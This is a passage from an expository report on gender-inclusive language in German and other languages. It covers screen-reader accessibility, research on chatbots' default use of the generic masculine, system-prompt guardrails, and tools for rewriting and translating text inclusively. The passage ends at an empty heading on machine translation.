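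The Deutscher Blinden- und Sehbehindertenverband (DBSV), the German association of blind and partially sighted people, acknowledges that inclusive language matters to society but advises against forms that rely on signs, including the colon. For writers who want a short form anyway, it recommends the star as the closest thing to an agreed sign. It also expects partially sighted people to find the colon and the underscore harder to see than the star, according to its web page on the subject, as quoted on the wiki of Haecksen, a feminist hackers' network.

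Visibility matters because partially sighted people often enlarge text a great deal. Bundesverband Trans*'s *Geschlechtergerechte Sprache im Bundesverband Trans* (2024) calls the colon's accessibility a myth, citing the DBSV, and says that trans and non-binary communities prefer the star. The Swiss leaflet, however, says that readers who use strong magnification can overlook either the star or the underscore, take the gap for a space and think the word has ended.

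Users can set some screen readers not to speak the star in words like "Lehrer*innen", which leaves a pause close to a glottal stop. The DBSV warns that this silences every star, including those that mark required fields in online forms. Users may then miss that a field is required. A rule that silences only stars between letters would avoid the problem. NVDA lets users write such rules as regular expressions, but few people will know how, so it would be better for developers to build the rule in.

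Developers of screen readers have had little reason to adapt to gender signs while writers use several. Bitzan (2021), in *Anmerkungen zur Schreibweise*, reports that the DBSV would like everyone to settle on one form, so that developers and people who read aloud could adapt to it. Bitzan concludes that writers should keep using the star to push developers towards a solution. Until developers provide one, blind readers have to deal with the problem. The spelling council could have helped by choosing a sign, but it left all of them outside the core of German spelling.

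The federal monitoring office updated its advice in November 2023. According to the University of Bremen's *Updated report on digital accessibility and gender symbols*, the office advises that everyone should be able to perceive, understand and reproduce a gender sign in print, in braille or through a screen reader. No current sign does well on all of these points. A public authority that must reach all its readers now is safer using "Lehrkräfte" or "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer", because every screen reader can already pronounce them.

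## What chatbots write by default, and what instructions change

Even if an authority tells its staff to write "Lehrkräfte", the wording of letters they draft with a chatbot also depends on what the chatbot writes when nobody mentions gender and how far an instruction changes that. Researchers have measured the default most thoroughly in French and the effect of an instruction most thoroughly in German.

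### French answers to everyday questions

Most tests of gender bias in language models make the model choose, for instance between "he" and "she". In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu looked at how models reply to ordinary requests, such as "Can goldfish survive in mint syrup?" They took the requests from four French collections and removed those about particular people, such as any that contained a name. They then drew 10,000 requests without a generic masculine and kept 4,556 with one, such as a question about the requirements for becoming a "sauveteur" (lifeguard).

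Six models answered them: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3. A program searched the answers for nouns for people, using a list of about 16,700 that the researchers had compiled from dictionaries and databases. Some of these nouns have other meanings ("facteur" can mean a postman or a factor), so GPT-4o mini checked each one in context. On a sample of 2,013 nouns, it agreed closely with human annotators (kappa 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

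On average, 27.57 per cent of the answers to the first set contained a generic masculine, as did 78.55 per cent of the answers to the second. These are shares of answers, and an answer about goldfish may not mention people at all. The researchers therefore also divided three counts by HN, the number of nouns for people in all the answers:

M = generic masculines / HN

I = inclusive forms / HN

N = neutral nouns / HN

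The inclusive forms are pairs, forms with a sign and neopronouns. Only "gens" (people), "personne" and "individu", the last two in the singular or plural, count as neutral nouns. A noun like "élève" (pupil) counts toward HN but not N, so N understates how much neutral wording the answers contain.

Two of the four collections also included answers that people had written, one by French Wikipedia users and one from Open Assistant, a set of sample conversations for training chatbots. This allows a comparison for the requests without a generic masculine:

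| Who wrote the answers | Answers with a generic masculine | M | I | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia users | 30.9% | 60.8% | 0.35% | 14.5% |
| The six models (lowest to highest) | 26.6–30.0% | 54.2–58.9% | 0.09–0.84% | 14.9–18.0% |
| Open Assistant contributors | 22.9% | 64.8% | 0.75% | 19.0% |

The models fall between the two groups of people in the share of answers that contain a generic masculine, but both groups used it for a larger share of nouns than any model did. The two measures differ because some texts mention people more often than others. The published figures imply that about 31 per cent of the Open Assistant answers mentioned someone, compared with 42 per cent of the Wikipedia answers and 35 to 41 per cent of the models' answers. Among the answers that mentioned people, 69 to 76 per cent contained a generic masculine, whether a person or a model wrote them. These models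 therefore wrote about people much as French speakers do online.

Every model used inclusive forms in fewer than one per cent of its answers to the first set. Llama used them most, often by adding a feminine ending in brackets, and sometimes got them wrong. It wrote "Monsieur(e)" in a letter to a teacher, although the feminine of "Monsieur" is "Madame". It also wrote "Mari(e)" for "husband" and "wife" in a vocabulary list, although the French for "wife" is "femme". No model used a neopronoun except to explain the term.

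Much of the rise from 28 to 79 per cent comes from the subject of the requests rather than from models copying the user's masculine nouns. A request that contains a noun for a person is about people, so the answer will be too, and an answer about becoming a "sauveteur" can hardly avoid the word. Among answers that mention people, the share with a generic masculine still rose clearly, from 69–76 per cent to 92–96 per cent. Doyen and Todirascu expected an increase, because a masculine noun in the request makes masculine nouns more likely in the answer.

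The counts have weaknesses. The program counted "homme" (man) and "monsieur" as generic masculines, and in the second set these two made up about 16 per cent of the occurrences of the fifteen most frequent nouns. "Homme" can mean humankind, but "monsieur" is never generic. The researchers also dropped answers that seemed to refer to a particular man, which removed between 28 and 66 per cent of the answers to the first set, depending on the model. The models' figures are therefore based on different selections of requests.

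### German with and without a system prompt

An organisation that offers a chatbot to its customers or staff, usually called the operator, can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The model continues a text that includes these instructions, so an instruction to prefer "Mitarbeitende" (employees) makes that word more probable in every answer.

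*Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) introduces GenScore-DE, a German test of how much such an instruction achieves. It covers 50 situations, ten each for work, professional roles, people and their characteristics, everyday life, and requests that assign the model a role, such as "You are a student". Each situation is written in a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version, for 150 prompts in total. In the paper's English example, the user asks for the daily tasks of an actor, an actress or a performer. Unlike the French experiment, this design keeps the subject constant while the gender changes.

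Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered the prompts, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each answer masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed according to fixed rules. "Mixed" covers paired forms and words with a gender sign. The Gender Neutrality Score is the share of answers labelled neutral or mixed, and the Gender Prompt Match is the share whose label matches the version of the prompt.

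The researchers ran the test once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt containing instructions to avoid the generic masculine, favour participles such as "Studierende", and use equal numbers of female and male first names.

| Score | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gender Neutrality Score | 12% | 42% |
| Gender Prompt Match | 47% | 24% |

Without the system prompt, 18 of the 150 German answers (12 per cent) were neutral. Fifty of the prompts were themselves neutral, so at least 32 of those still got a masculine or feminine answer.

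The instruction more than tripled the neutrality score, but 87 answers were still masculine or feminine. Schmidt and Hess describe the fall in the second score as an expected trade-off. Some fall was unavoidable, because a model that wrote neutrally every time would match only the 50 neutral prompts and score 33 per cent. The actual score was even lower, partly because an answer labelled "mixed" matches no version of the prompt.

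A lower match is a fault only for some requests. Someone who uses "Schauspieler" (actor) out of habit loses nothing if the answer says "Schauspielende", but someone who asks about actresses, perhaps because their working conditions differ from men's, needs an answer about women. The neutrality score rises when the model removes gender in either case, so an operator who tuned a system prompt to this score alone could end up with a chatbot that cannot write about women. A better instruction would ask for neutral wording only when people's gender is unknown or mixed.

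When the judging model labelled the same answers again, it repeated 99 per cent of its labels, which shows that it is consistent but not that it is accurate. The researchers checked the results by hand for plausibility but don't report how often the labels agreed with human ones. A large model can recognise a feminine ending easily enough, and the French study's check on nouns supports this. A single label for a whole text is cruder, because one answer can contain both "Mitarbeitende" and "Kunden" (customers, masculine). Schmidt and Hess call their framework a prototype and point out that it measures grammatical markers and ignores stereotypes.

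Gender-neutral nouns do not guarantee that a model's text, or a reader's mental image, is neutral. A model's story can begin with "die Lehrkraft" and go on to describe a man. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight small models to describe invented people, using prompts with "die Person" (feminine) and "der Mensch" (masculine). They report that such seemingly neutral nouns still influence gender in the descriptions. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models favour men when they generate media in local languages.

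Doyen and Todirascu, like Schmidt and Hess, tested models several generations older than those people use in late 2026. Newer models follow instructions far more reliably, so a current chatbot with the same system prompt would very likely score well above 42 per cent. The default use of the masculine depends on the training text and the developer's choices in training, so greater capability alone will probably not change it.

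### A system prompt for German in detail

Telling a model to "use inclusive language" doesn't specify which of the many German forms it should write. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, had to answer that question for 42 languages and dialects in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*. They wanted to stop software from misgendering people, so they wrote a guardrail for each language, here a set of instructions that an operator adds to the prompt.

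They started from Microsoft's style guides and asked ten native speakers of each language how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2, and English reached 4.7. German scored only 3.7 for Germany and 3.8 for Switzerland, and the speakers disagreed strongly with one another. The main cause was a recommendation to use the gender star. Some wanted it, while others objected that the spelling council had not accepted it. The researchers then revised the German instructions, which now contain these rules:

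| Rule | Examples in the guardrail |
|---|---|
| Prefer neutral nouns | words ending in "-kraft", "-personal" or "-leute"; "Eltern" (parents) |
| Avoid new words that sound unnatural | "Team" instead of "Mannschaft" |
| Use the plural for general statements | "Personen", "Menschen" |
| Replace possessives with articles | "das Dokument" instead of "sein/ihr Dokument" |
| Use the star if no neutral word exists, but sparingly and only if the user has already done so | "Benutzer*innen" (users) |
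| Use the pronouns that a real person prefers | "er", "sie" |

Most of this is ordinary advice for neutral rewording. "Mannschaft" is an odd example, because it is an old and common word for a team. The likely objection is that it contains "Mann".

The rule about the star is a sensible compromise, but it is incomplete. When no neutral word exists, the guardrail forbids both the masculine alone and the paired form, and permits the star only for people who use it. For everyone else, the model has to break one of the rules. The guardrail also doesn't cover users who write the colon. An operator who adopts the text should add that the model may use the paired form as a last resort and should match whichever sign the user has chosen.

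The researchers tested the guardrails by having GPT-4o summarise 20 transcripts of invented meetings per language, with and without the instructions. Three native speakers judged the summaries in each of 27 languages and dialects. With the instructions, the share of summaries that assumed someone's gender without evidence fell from 70 to 24 per cent, and the share that got a known gender wrong fell from 26 to 14 per cent. Quality ratings rose slightly. Mistakes increased in a few languages, including Spanish and, by a wide margin, Russian, so operators need to test each language separately.

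The 70 per cent figure is weak evidence about normal use, because the prompt in both conditions told the model to specify every participant's gender, which invites guesses. The only variety of German tested was the Swiss one, and the test concerned references to individuals, so it does not show how well models follow the rule about the star.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about automatic judges. GPT-4o agreed moderately with the native speakers on unfounded assumptions about gender (kappa 0.42), but only slightly on mistakes (0.14) and hardly at all on quality (0.03). Software can count endings reliably, but people still have to judge whether a text refers to someone correctly.

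### Who sets the default

A chatbot without instructions still has to use some form, and if that is left to the training data, it will mostly be the masculine. The model's developer, the operator, the user and lawmakers each have some claim to decide which form it uses.

Laws and bans on particular forms bind public bodies, so they largely determine which forms a ministry's chatbot should use but have little bearing on other chatbots. A federal authority in Germany would instruct its system to use neutral or paired forms and avoid the gender star. The same instruction would be an arbitrary restriction in a general chatbot that a novelist uses at home.

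Operators have a strong claim to choose the style of text that goes out in their name. An insurer may set the style of its chatbot's letters to customers, just as it does for its employees' letters. The claim is weaker when the software helps users write their own texts. A company that builds a writing assistant into its email program has no good reason to decide whether a customer's private invitation says "Freunde" or "Freund*innen" (friends).

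OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes general rules for such conflicts in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as the company's formal framework for how its models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order of authority as platform, developer, user and guideline. The platform is OpenAI, and the developer is the operator, meaning the business that builds a product on the model.

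Guidelines rank last in authority, and context alone can override them. OpenAI (2025) says it puts as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic. Its example is a guideline against swearing, which no longer applies once a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. A default for German nouns would fit at the same level, and a user would change it just by writing "Kolleg:innen" (colleagues).

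Taken literally, this order would let a company's rule against the star override a customer's request for it. That is defensible for general wording but much less so for how the company addresses the customer, as the case against Deutsche Bahn showed. The guardrail deals with this by treating a real person's pronouns separately from the star.

According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a trade press summary, operators may adjust a chatbot's communication style but may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Telling a chatbot to use or avoid the gender star is a style instruction, but many Germans regard either choice as political. Operators can avoid suspicion of a hidden agenda by telling users which form the chatbot uses and letting them change it.

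### Mirroring the user

One way to avoid choosing a default is to have the chatbot copy the user's forms. If a user writes "Schüler*innen" (pupils), the chatbot uses the star too, and if the user writes "Schüler", it uses the masculine. This keeps the company out of a dispute that German speakers have not settled. It also keeps documents consistent, because paragraphs the chatbot adds will match the user's own. Sitaram and colleagues reached a limited version of this rule after their native speakers could not agree.

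A gender star in a user's message is better evidence of preference than the masculine. Hardly anyone types a star by accident, but most people write the masculine without thinking, so it shows little about what they would choose if asked. A chatbot that always mirrors the user's form therefore treats a habit as a preference. It also works against users who would like a better wording but don't know one, and who might have turned to a chatbot for that reason.

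Adapting to a user's style can have unintended effects. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers gave language models prompts in styles associated with women or with men. Hedges, tag questions and expressive adjectives, which they classed as typical of women, led to less sophisticated and less formal answers. Mirroring of the prompt's complexity did not explain the difference, and neither did a woman's or man's name at the end of the prompt. A chatbot that inferred someone's preferred form of German from the general style of their messages, or from their history, could easily infer their sex too and answer them differently because of it. Copying a form the user has already written carries much less of this risk.

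A chatbot that mirrors the user's language also ignores the reader. A teacher may use gender stars in a chat and then ask for a letter to the Bavarian education ministry, whose rules exclude them. A student may write only masculine nouns and then ask for a notice to a group with a non-binary member. In both cases the right form depends on the recipient, and the chatbot can use what it knows about the recipient or ask.

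These considerations favour copying gender signs, such as the star, when the user has typed them, and otherwise using neutral nouns and plurals, with the paired form where no neutral word exists. This default is not perfectly even-handed, because users who prefer the star only have to type it once, while those who prefer the generic masculine have to ask for it. Defenders of the generic masculine can reasonably object that the chatbot is correcting their German unasked. The chatbot can meet most of that objection by using the masculine from then on when a user asks for it.

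### Does generated text feed back into the models?

Language models produce a growing share of the text on the internet, which also supplies much of their training material. Schmidt and Hess describe how this could entrench the generic masculine. Users write prompts in the masculine because it is common, and the model answers in the masculine too. Some of the answers end up on websites or in logged conversations that developers use for further training, so the next model is trained on even fewer inclusive forms. Doyen and Todirascu add that reading generated text online and talking to chatbots could each influence how people write.

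Both studies measured what models write at one point in time, so neither measured the loop, which is a change over several generations of models.

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Let h be the share of references to people that use inclusive forms in text by humans, and x the share in a model's whole training text. Suppose the model produces inclusive forms at a rate of r times x, and that a fraction a of the next model's training text comes from the current one. The next training text then has the share

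x' = (1 − a) × h + a × r × x

If h is 10 per cent and a and r are both one half, the share of inclusive forms falls from 10 per cent to 7.5, then to about 6.9, and settles at about 6.7. Inclusive forms become rarer but don't disappear, because people go on writing them. They disappear only if people begin to copy the models, so that h falls as well. If r is 1, nothing changes, and if r is greater than 1, inclusive forms spread.

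The loop therefore depends on whether models write inclusive forms less often than the people they learn from. In the French comparison, four of the six models used inclusive forms for a smaller share of their nouns than either group of people, one matched the lower group, and Llama exceeded both. These forms were so rare that most of the differences could be due to chance. The generic masculine made up a smaller share of the nouns in the models' answers than in the human ones, which is the opposite of what the loop requires. But the comparison covers only two collections of human answers, and neither is a sample of the models' training data.

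Writers also tend to call men by their surname ("Fermi") and women by their full name or first name ("Samantha Cristoforetti" or "Samantha"). De Cesare (2026), in *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*, analysed 420 texts that GPT-4 had written about 140 well-known Italian and French women and men. The texts reproduced this bias and in some cases amplified it. This is evidence that a model can exaggerate human habits in naming people, but whether later models learn the exaggerated habit is untested here too.

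The feedback loop could also favor neutral wording. If many operators instruct their chatbots to write "Mitarbeitende" and "Studierende", the generated text on the internet will contain more neutral wording than people would have produced, and later models will learn from it. To measure the effect, a study would have to compare the forms used in texts from before and after chatbots came into wide use. For German, it would also have to account for the news agency dpa's policy change and the state bans, which altered usage in the same years.

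## Rewriting existing text into inclusive forms

An authority that adopts inclusive wording usually has years of forms, regulations and web pages written in the generic masculine. Instructing a chatbot to write new text inclusively doesn't change these, so someone has to rewrite them. Researchers have built several kinds of software to help.

### What the task involves

Rewriting a text into inclusive forms requires finding the nouns for people, deciding whether each one refers to specific men or to people of any gender, replacing nouns of the second kind with inclusive forms, and changing the words that must agree with them.

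A word list finds most of the nouns, though some have a second meaning. "Leiter" can mean the head of a department or a ladder.

Deciding whom a noun refers to is much harder. In the sentence "1912 wählten die Bürger ein neues Parlament" (in 1912 the citizens elected a new parliament), "Bürger" means men, because German women could not yet vote. Changing it to "Bürgerinnen und Bürger" would make the sentence false. If the year is 1919, the same word includes women, who voted for the national assembly that January. The grammar is identical in both sentences, so a program needs historical information to rewrite both correctly. *INCLUSIFY* (Pomerenke, 2022) gives a similar example, in which software must determine whether all citizens may vote or only the male ones.

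Trained people don't always agree either. When two linguists independently rewrote the same Polish texts for Wróblewska and Żuk, one changed about 87 per cent of the words the other changed, and the figure was about 90 per cent the other way round.

Neutral wording is safer than a paired form when a program cannot tell whether a group included women. "1912 wählten die Wahlberechtigten ein neues Parlament" (in 1912 those entitled to vote elected a new parliament) is true whether or not women could vote, while a paired form would assert that they could. However, a historian may want the sentence to show that only men voted.

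Agreement requires the most rewriting in the singular, where articles, adjectives and pronouns also mark gender. Pomerenke's example is an advertisement for "einen talentierten Professor, der Meister seines Faches ist" (a talented professor who is a master of his subject). With asterisks and slashes, it becomes "eine\*n talentierte\*n Professor\*in, der/die Meister\*in seines/ihres Faches ist", which Pomerenke considers hardly legible.

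English needs far fewer changes. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) uses rules to replace "he" and "she" with "they", and analyses the sentence to decide whether "her" should become "them" or "their". A second component corrects errors such as "they knows".

### Rules and word lists

INCLUSIFY came out of a 2021 project with Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research, whose staff wanted to write inclusively but often found it difficult. Its database has about 3,500 neutral replacements from an online dictionary and about 3,800 nouns in both masculine and feminine forms. Pomerenke collected these nouns by searching newspaper texts for words with a gender sign.

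The program reduces each word in a text to its dictionary form, so that "Lehrern" matches "Lehrer". It also removes the first part of a compound, so that "Sportlehrer" (PE teacher) matches too. When it finds a noun on the list, it puts the replacement in the same case and gives the article and adjective the replacement's gender and number. "Mit dem neuen Lehrer" (with the new teacher) would become "mit der neuen Lehrkraft", which is still dative but now feminine. The program doesn't adjust relative clauses or pronouns in later sentences, so "der" in "dem neuen Lehrer, der aus Köln kommt" (the new teacher, who comes from Cologne) would wrongly stay masculine.

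Pomerenke tested the program on 400 sentences from the web. Most came from inclusive texts, and Pomerenke had changed their inclusive words back to the generic masculine by hand, so the original sentence served as the correct answer. The program found 89 per cent of the words that needed changing (recall), and 82 per cent of the words it marked did need changing (precision). It was worse at suggesting replacements, with the correct sentence among its first five suggestions in 44 per cent of cases and somewhere on the list in 54 per cent.

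The program's precision would be lower on newspaper text. It marks every masculine noun on its list, even when the noun refers to a particular man. Such uses are rare in job advertisements and other texts full of inclusive words. Nearly all its marks on "Präsident" in a newspaper would be wrong, for example, because the press almost always uses that word for a particular man.

GeNRe, a French system by Doyen and Todirascu that replaces plural nouns with collective ones, also uses rules. Its dictionary has 315 collective nouns, but 164 of them are words like "anglophonie" for the speakers of a language, which leaves 151 for all other groups.

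The main measure for GeNRe was the word error rate, which compares a program's output with a version that a person has rewritten:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted to turn the output into the human version, which has N words. On 500 sentences from Wikipedia and the European Parliament, the rate was 12.5 per cent for the unchanged originals and 3.8 per cent after the rules were applied. Every test sentence contained a noun from the dictionary, so the result does not show how GeNRe handles the many nouns missing from the dictionary.

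Most of GeNRe's errors concern agreement. In one sentence, the singular "l'actorat local" (the local group of actors) kept the plural verb "veulent" (want). Other errors change the meaning. In one original sentence, Niger's army regrets the loss of an armoured vehicle that Niger's soldiers had destroyed. GeNRe replaced "soldiers" with "army", so the army regrets the loss of a vehicle it had destroyed itself. The original was already odd, but the rewrite is odder because it attributes to the whole army what some soldiers did.

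### Learning from pairs of sentences

A model can also learn to rewrite text by training on many sentence pairs, each with a masculine and an inclusive version of the same sentence. Hardly any such pairs exist for German. Researchers could produce them by applying rules to masculine text, but the model would then learn the rules' mistakes.

*Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* creates training data by starting from text that is already inclusive. The researchers collected German web sentences containing inclusive forms and translated them into English and back with ordinary translation software. The gender marking is lost in English, and in a sample about 90 per cent of the inclusive forms came back as masculine. "Jede Begegnung mit einem\*r Schüler\*in" (every encounter with a pupil), for example, came back with "einem Schüler". The translation also changed other words, so the researchers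 copied only the masculine forms into the original sentence. They then trained a model to turn the masculine version into the original.

This gave 8.8 million pairs. Any translation errors are in the input, while people wrote the text that the model learns to produce. The method also avoids the problem with "Leiter", because "Leiter\*in" never means "ladder". Singular forms were rare on the web, so the researchers had a language model write more of them and trained the translation software to produce feminine forms as well.

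They tested the model on 1,200 sentences from German newspapers of the 1990s and compared it with a rule-based program by Diesner-Mayer and Seidel. The table shows the word error rates in per cent:

| Type of sentence | Unchanged | Rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Masculine forms | 19.1 | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| Feminine forms | 22.1 | 22.2 | 13.0 |
| Plural | 16.0 | 10.4 | 4.7 |
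| Singular | 24.1 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The trained model did better than the rules overall only because the researchers included as many feminine forms as masculine ones, and the rules don't cover feminine forms. The rules would have worked better for someone who mainly wants to replace the generic masculine. The trained model did very well on plurals but hardly improved singulars, where people also find the gender star hardest.

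This test also doesn't require deciding whom a noun refers to, because the correct answers use inclusive forms even for particular people. The researchers' reason is that the input may come from translation software that got the person's gender wrong. That is a good reason when the person's gender is unknown, but a newspaper that used such a program would lose correct information about the people it covers.

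The researchers also asked 294 volunteers, recruited through groups that oppose gender discrimination, to rate how gender-fair six paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the model's versions 2.93 and versions by a person 3.98. About 68 per cent disagreed that an error-free masculine text is better than an inclusive one with mistakes, though people without a commitment to inclusive language might well answer differently.

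The mistakes are easy to notice. In the rules of a card game, the model wrote "der nächste Spieler\*innen", a singular article with a plural noun, and left "er" (he) unchanged elsewhere in the rules. In a report about the non-binary actor Ezra Miller, it kept "er" for Miller in one sentence and wrote "er\*sie" in another. It also added a gender star to the word for a visitor whom the original identified as a woman.

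Wróblewska and Żuk instead trained a model on the Polish passages that linguists had rewritten by hand. They used instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of a request and the desired answer. Each of the 23,532 training examples contains a request to edit a passage, the passage itself and its inclusive version. The linguists had left masculine nouns unchanged where these referred to men, so the model could also learn when not to change a noun.

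Several inclusive versions of a sentence can be correct, so the researchers first expanded all short forms into full masculine and feminine words and ignored word order. They then compared the words that a model had added with those that the linguists had added. The score combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best model, the Polish Bielik with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.5 out of 100 before training and 68.7 afterwards. Its precision was 72.7 and its recall 65.1, so it missed about a third of the required changes, and a proofreader would have to read the whole text, not just the model's edits. Training hardly affected the model's general knowledge, as its score on a Polish exam-style test fell by less than one percentage point.

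Good training pairs matter more than model size. In *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations*, Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño (2025) trained small models to write Italian with the schwa, using only 2,278 pairs that one of them had written. They scored each model by multiplying two percentages. The first is how many of the words for people that the test looks for appear in the output, and the second is how many of those have the correct schwa form. The best model, IT5, has only 220 million parameters and reached 84 per cent on the first and 80 per cent on the second, for a score of 67 per cent.

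IT5 also wrongly added a schwa about 16 times for every 100 words that the test checks. The models' typical errors were changing only part of a phrase, as in "lə miə amicə tedesca" (my German friend), where "tedesca" is still feminine, and changing nouns that have the same form for everyone, such as "atleta" (athlete).

In *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025) trained models on 162,778 sentence pairs for neutral wording. Language models had written many of the sentences, and the two sentences in a pair did not always mean the same thing. Models trained on all the pairs produced more neutral sentences but also invented content. Those trained only on the half of the pairs with the most similar sentences preserved the meaning but often left the gender unchanged.

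### Asking a general model

Piergentili and colleagues tested how well eleven language models could rewrite Italian sentences in gender-neutral form, giving them written instructions and eight examples but no further training. The 750 sentences came from a translation test set, and all contained gendered words that the meaning does not require. For example, "Spero di essere stato chiaro" (I hope I have been clear), which suggests a male speaker, can become "Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto" (I hope I have expressed this point clearly).

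The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each rewritten sentence was neutral and BERTScore to measure how closely it kept the meaning. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their meaning. Professional translators' neutral versions scored 0.933 on average against the gendered ones, and the researchers set the threshold for human quality one standard deviation lower, at 0.879.

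Nearly all models stayed above this limit, but most did so by changing too little. Only GPT-4.1 did well on both measures, with 89 per cent of its sentences neutral and a BERTScore of 0.932. Longer instructions did not consistently work better than a single sentence, nor did Italian instructions consistently work better than English ones. The judge came from the same company as GPT-4.1 and could have the same weaknesses, although earlier tests had found this method of judging highly accurate.

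Models with a few billion parameters did much worse when given only instructions. The Polish model Bielik scored 3.1 with a detailed English system prompt and 68.7 after training. Its score before training was low partly because it rewrote too freely, and the measure counts every unnecessary new word as an error. For the Italian schwa, the best result without training was 31, from a model given 32 examples.

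Sometimes a model mainly needs a list of the right words. Doyen and Todirascu asked Claude 3 Opus to replace masculine nouns with collective ones, and its word error rate was 12.3 per cent, almost the same as for the unchanged text. When they named the right collective noun in the request, the rate fell to 4.5 per cent. Without that noun, the model had changed a debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to the "négoce" (trade) of Lübeck.

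All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current chatbot would very probably make far fewer grammatical mistakes. It could also use the fact that German women could not vote in 1912. But it still cannot determine from a sentence in a company's minutes whether "die Ingenieure" (the engineers) at a meeting were all men, because that information is not in the text.

### What each system can write

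The scores above come from different languages, tests and measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. It is more useful to compare what each system can produce and how it treats masculine nouns that refer to men.

| System | Forms it writes | Masculine nouns that refer to men |
|---|---|---|
| Pomerenke, German | Neutral words, paired forms, capital I or any sign | Marks them for change |
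| *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, German | Gender star | Changes them by design |
| Doyen and Todirascu, French | Collective nouns, for groups only | Changes them if they are plural and in the dictionary |
| Wróblewska and Żuk, Polish | Paired forms, slash, star for women and men, neutral wording | Learned from examples to leave them |
| Piergentili and colleagues, Italian | Neutral wording | Not tested |
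| Mainardi and colleagues, Italian | Schwa | Not tested |

A German ministry could not use the star model as it stands, because the star is not part of official spelling. Replacing the star with a colon or an underscore takes a single command, but turning "Student\*innen" into "Studierende" requires another rewriting system. The Polish model suits authorities better, although it leaves out non-binary people except where its wording happens to be neutral. The detailed instructions in the Italian study exclude the schwa, the asterisk and paired forms. An operator could reverse each of these rules by editing a line of text, and this flexibility is the main advantage of a chatbot over a specialised system.

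### Writing tools

Most writers use inclusive-language software like a spelling checker. Pomerenke surveyed the German tools in 2022. Scribbr, a commercial service, marked masculine nouns in an uploaded PDF and explained the alternatives, but the user had to make the changes in the original document. Gender app, an add-in for Microsoft Word, replaced a noun when the user clicked on a suggestion, but it did not adjust the grammar and only reminded the user to check it. Fairlanguage, a prototype browser extension, worked in the text fields of websites and did not adjust the grammar either.

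Another prototype, Genderly, learned from human-annotated texts. It could often distinguish masculine nouns that referred to particular men from those used generically, which the word lists could not.

Some of the federal employees Pomerenke's team interviewed wanted a tool that would convert a whole text automatically. Others preferred suggestions, and the team agreed because suggestions with explanations teach people to write inclusively. A better reason to prefer suggestions is that the writer usually knows whether "die Ingenieure" were all men. With suggestions, the writer decides for each noun instead of having to look for that decision among dozens of automatic changes.

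Going through every noun is too slow for someone with several hundred old web pages. A sensible compromise is to have a chatbot rewrite the text with tracked changes and list separately the nouns whose reference is unclear, though a person still has to read the result. Editors can use the same approach in a newsroom or publishing system, where a plug-in can also store the house style and exempt quotations.

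### Removing the forms

Converting inclusive text back to the generic masculine is easier, because a star or colon marks the words to change. A simple search pattern can find them, and nobody has to decide whom they refer to. Pomerenke also lists a browser extension that makes this conversion on websites using simple rules.

Finding the words is only the beginning, however. Deleting only the star leaves the feminine plural, and deleting the ending as well often gives a wrong form:

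| Inclusive form | Without star and ending | Correct masculine | Paired form |
|---|---|---|---|
| die Lehrer\*innen | die Lehrer | die Lehrer | die Lehrerinnen und Lehrer |
| den Lehrer\*innen | den Lehrer | den Lehrern | den Lehrerinnen und Lehrern |
| die Student\*innen | die Student | die Studenten | die Studentinnen und Studenten |
| die Ärzt\*innen | die Ärzt | die Ärzte | die Ärztinnen und Ärzte |

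A list of nouns with their masculine and feminine forms, like the one in INCLUSIFY, is enough for most plural cases. Singular cases require analysing the whole sentence, because articles, adjectives and pronouns may also contain signs. Language models are well suited to this, and the Foreign Ministry is reportedly using artificial intelligence to remove its remaining stars. A developer could also train a specialised model on the 8.8 million German pairs by swapping input and output.

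Neutral wording is much harder to undo than gender signs, since "Lehrkräfte" contains no sign and many people use it without thinking of gender. Some signs should stay, for example in quotations, book titles and the names of organisations. If a text uses "Künstler\*in" for a particular non-binary artist, a program that replaces it with the masculine or a paired form would misgender that person, so an editor has to check singular forms that refer to a named person.

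## Machine translation without added gender

The English sentence "The doctor called the students" doesn't specify anyone's gender. The most likely German translation, "Der Arzt rief die Studenten an", makes the doctor a man and puts the students in the masculine plural. "Die Ärztin rief die Studentinnen an", with a woman doctor and women students, fits the English equally well. Italian requires the same choice, between "Il medico ha chiamato gli studenti" and "La dottoressa ha chiamato le studentesse". Translation programs tend to pick the version that is most probable given their training text, which for most occupations is the masculine.

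A masculine form in a machine translation is harder to interpret than one that a German author wrote. An author who writes "der Arzt" about a particular doctor normally knows that the doctor is a man. Someone who reads a translation can't tell whether the source text indicated a man or the program chose the masculine itself.

Gender-neutral translation marks no gender in the target text when the source gives none. "The students" can become "die Studierenden", but German has no neutral noun that means exactly "doctor", so a translator would have to write "die Ärztin oder der Arzt" for "the doctor" or rebuild the sentence.

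### What systems write without instructions

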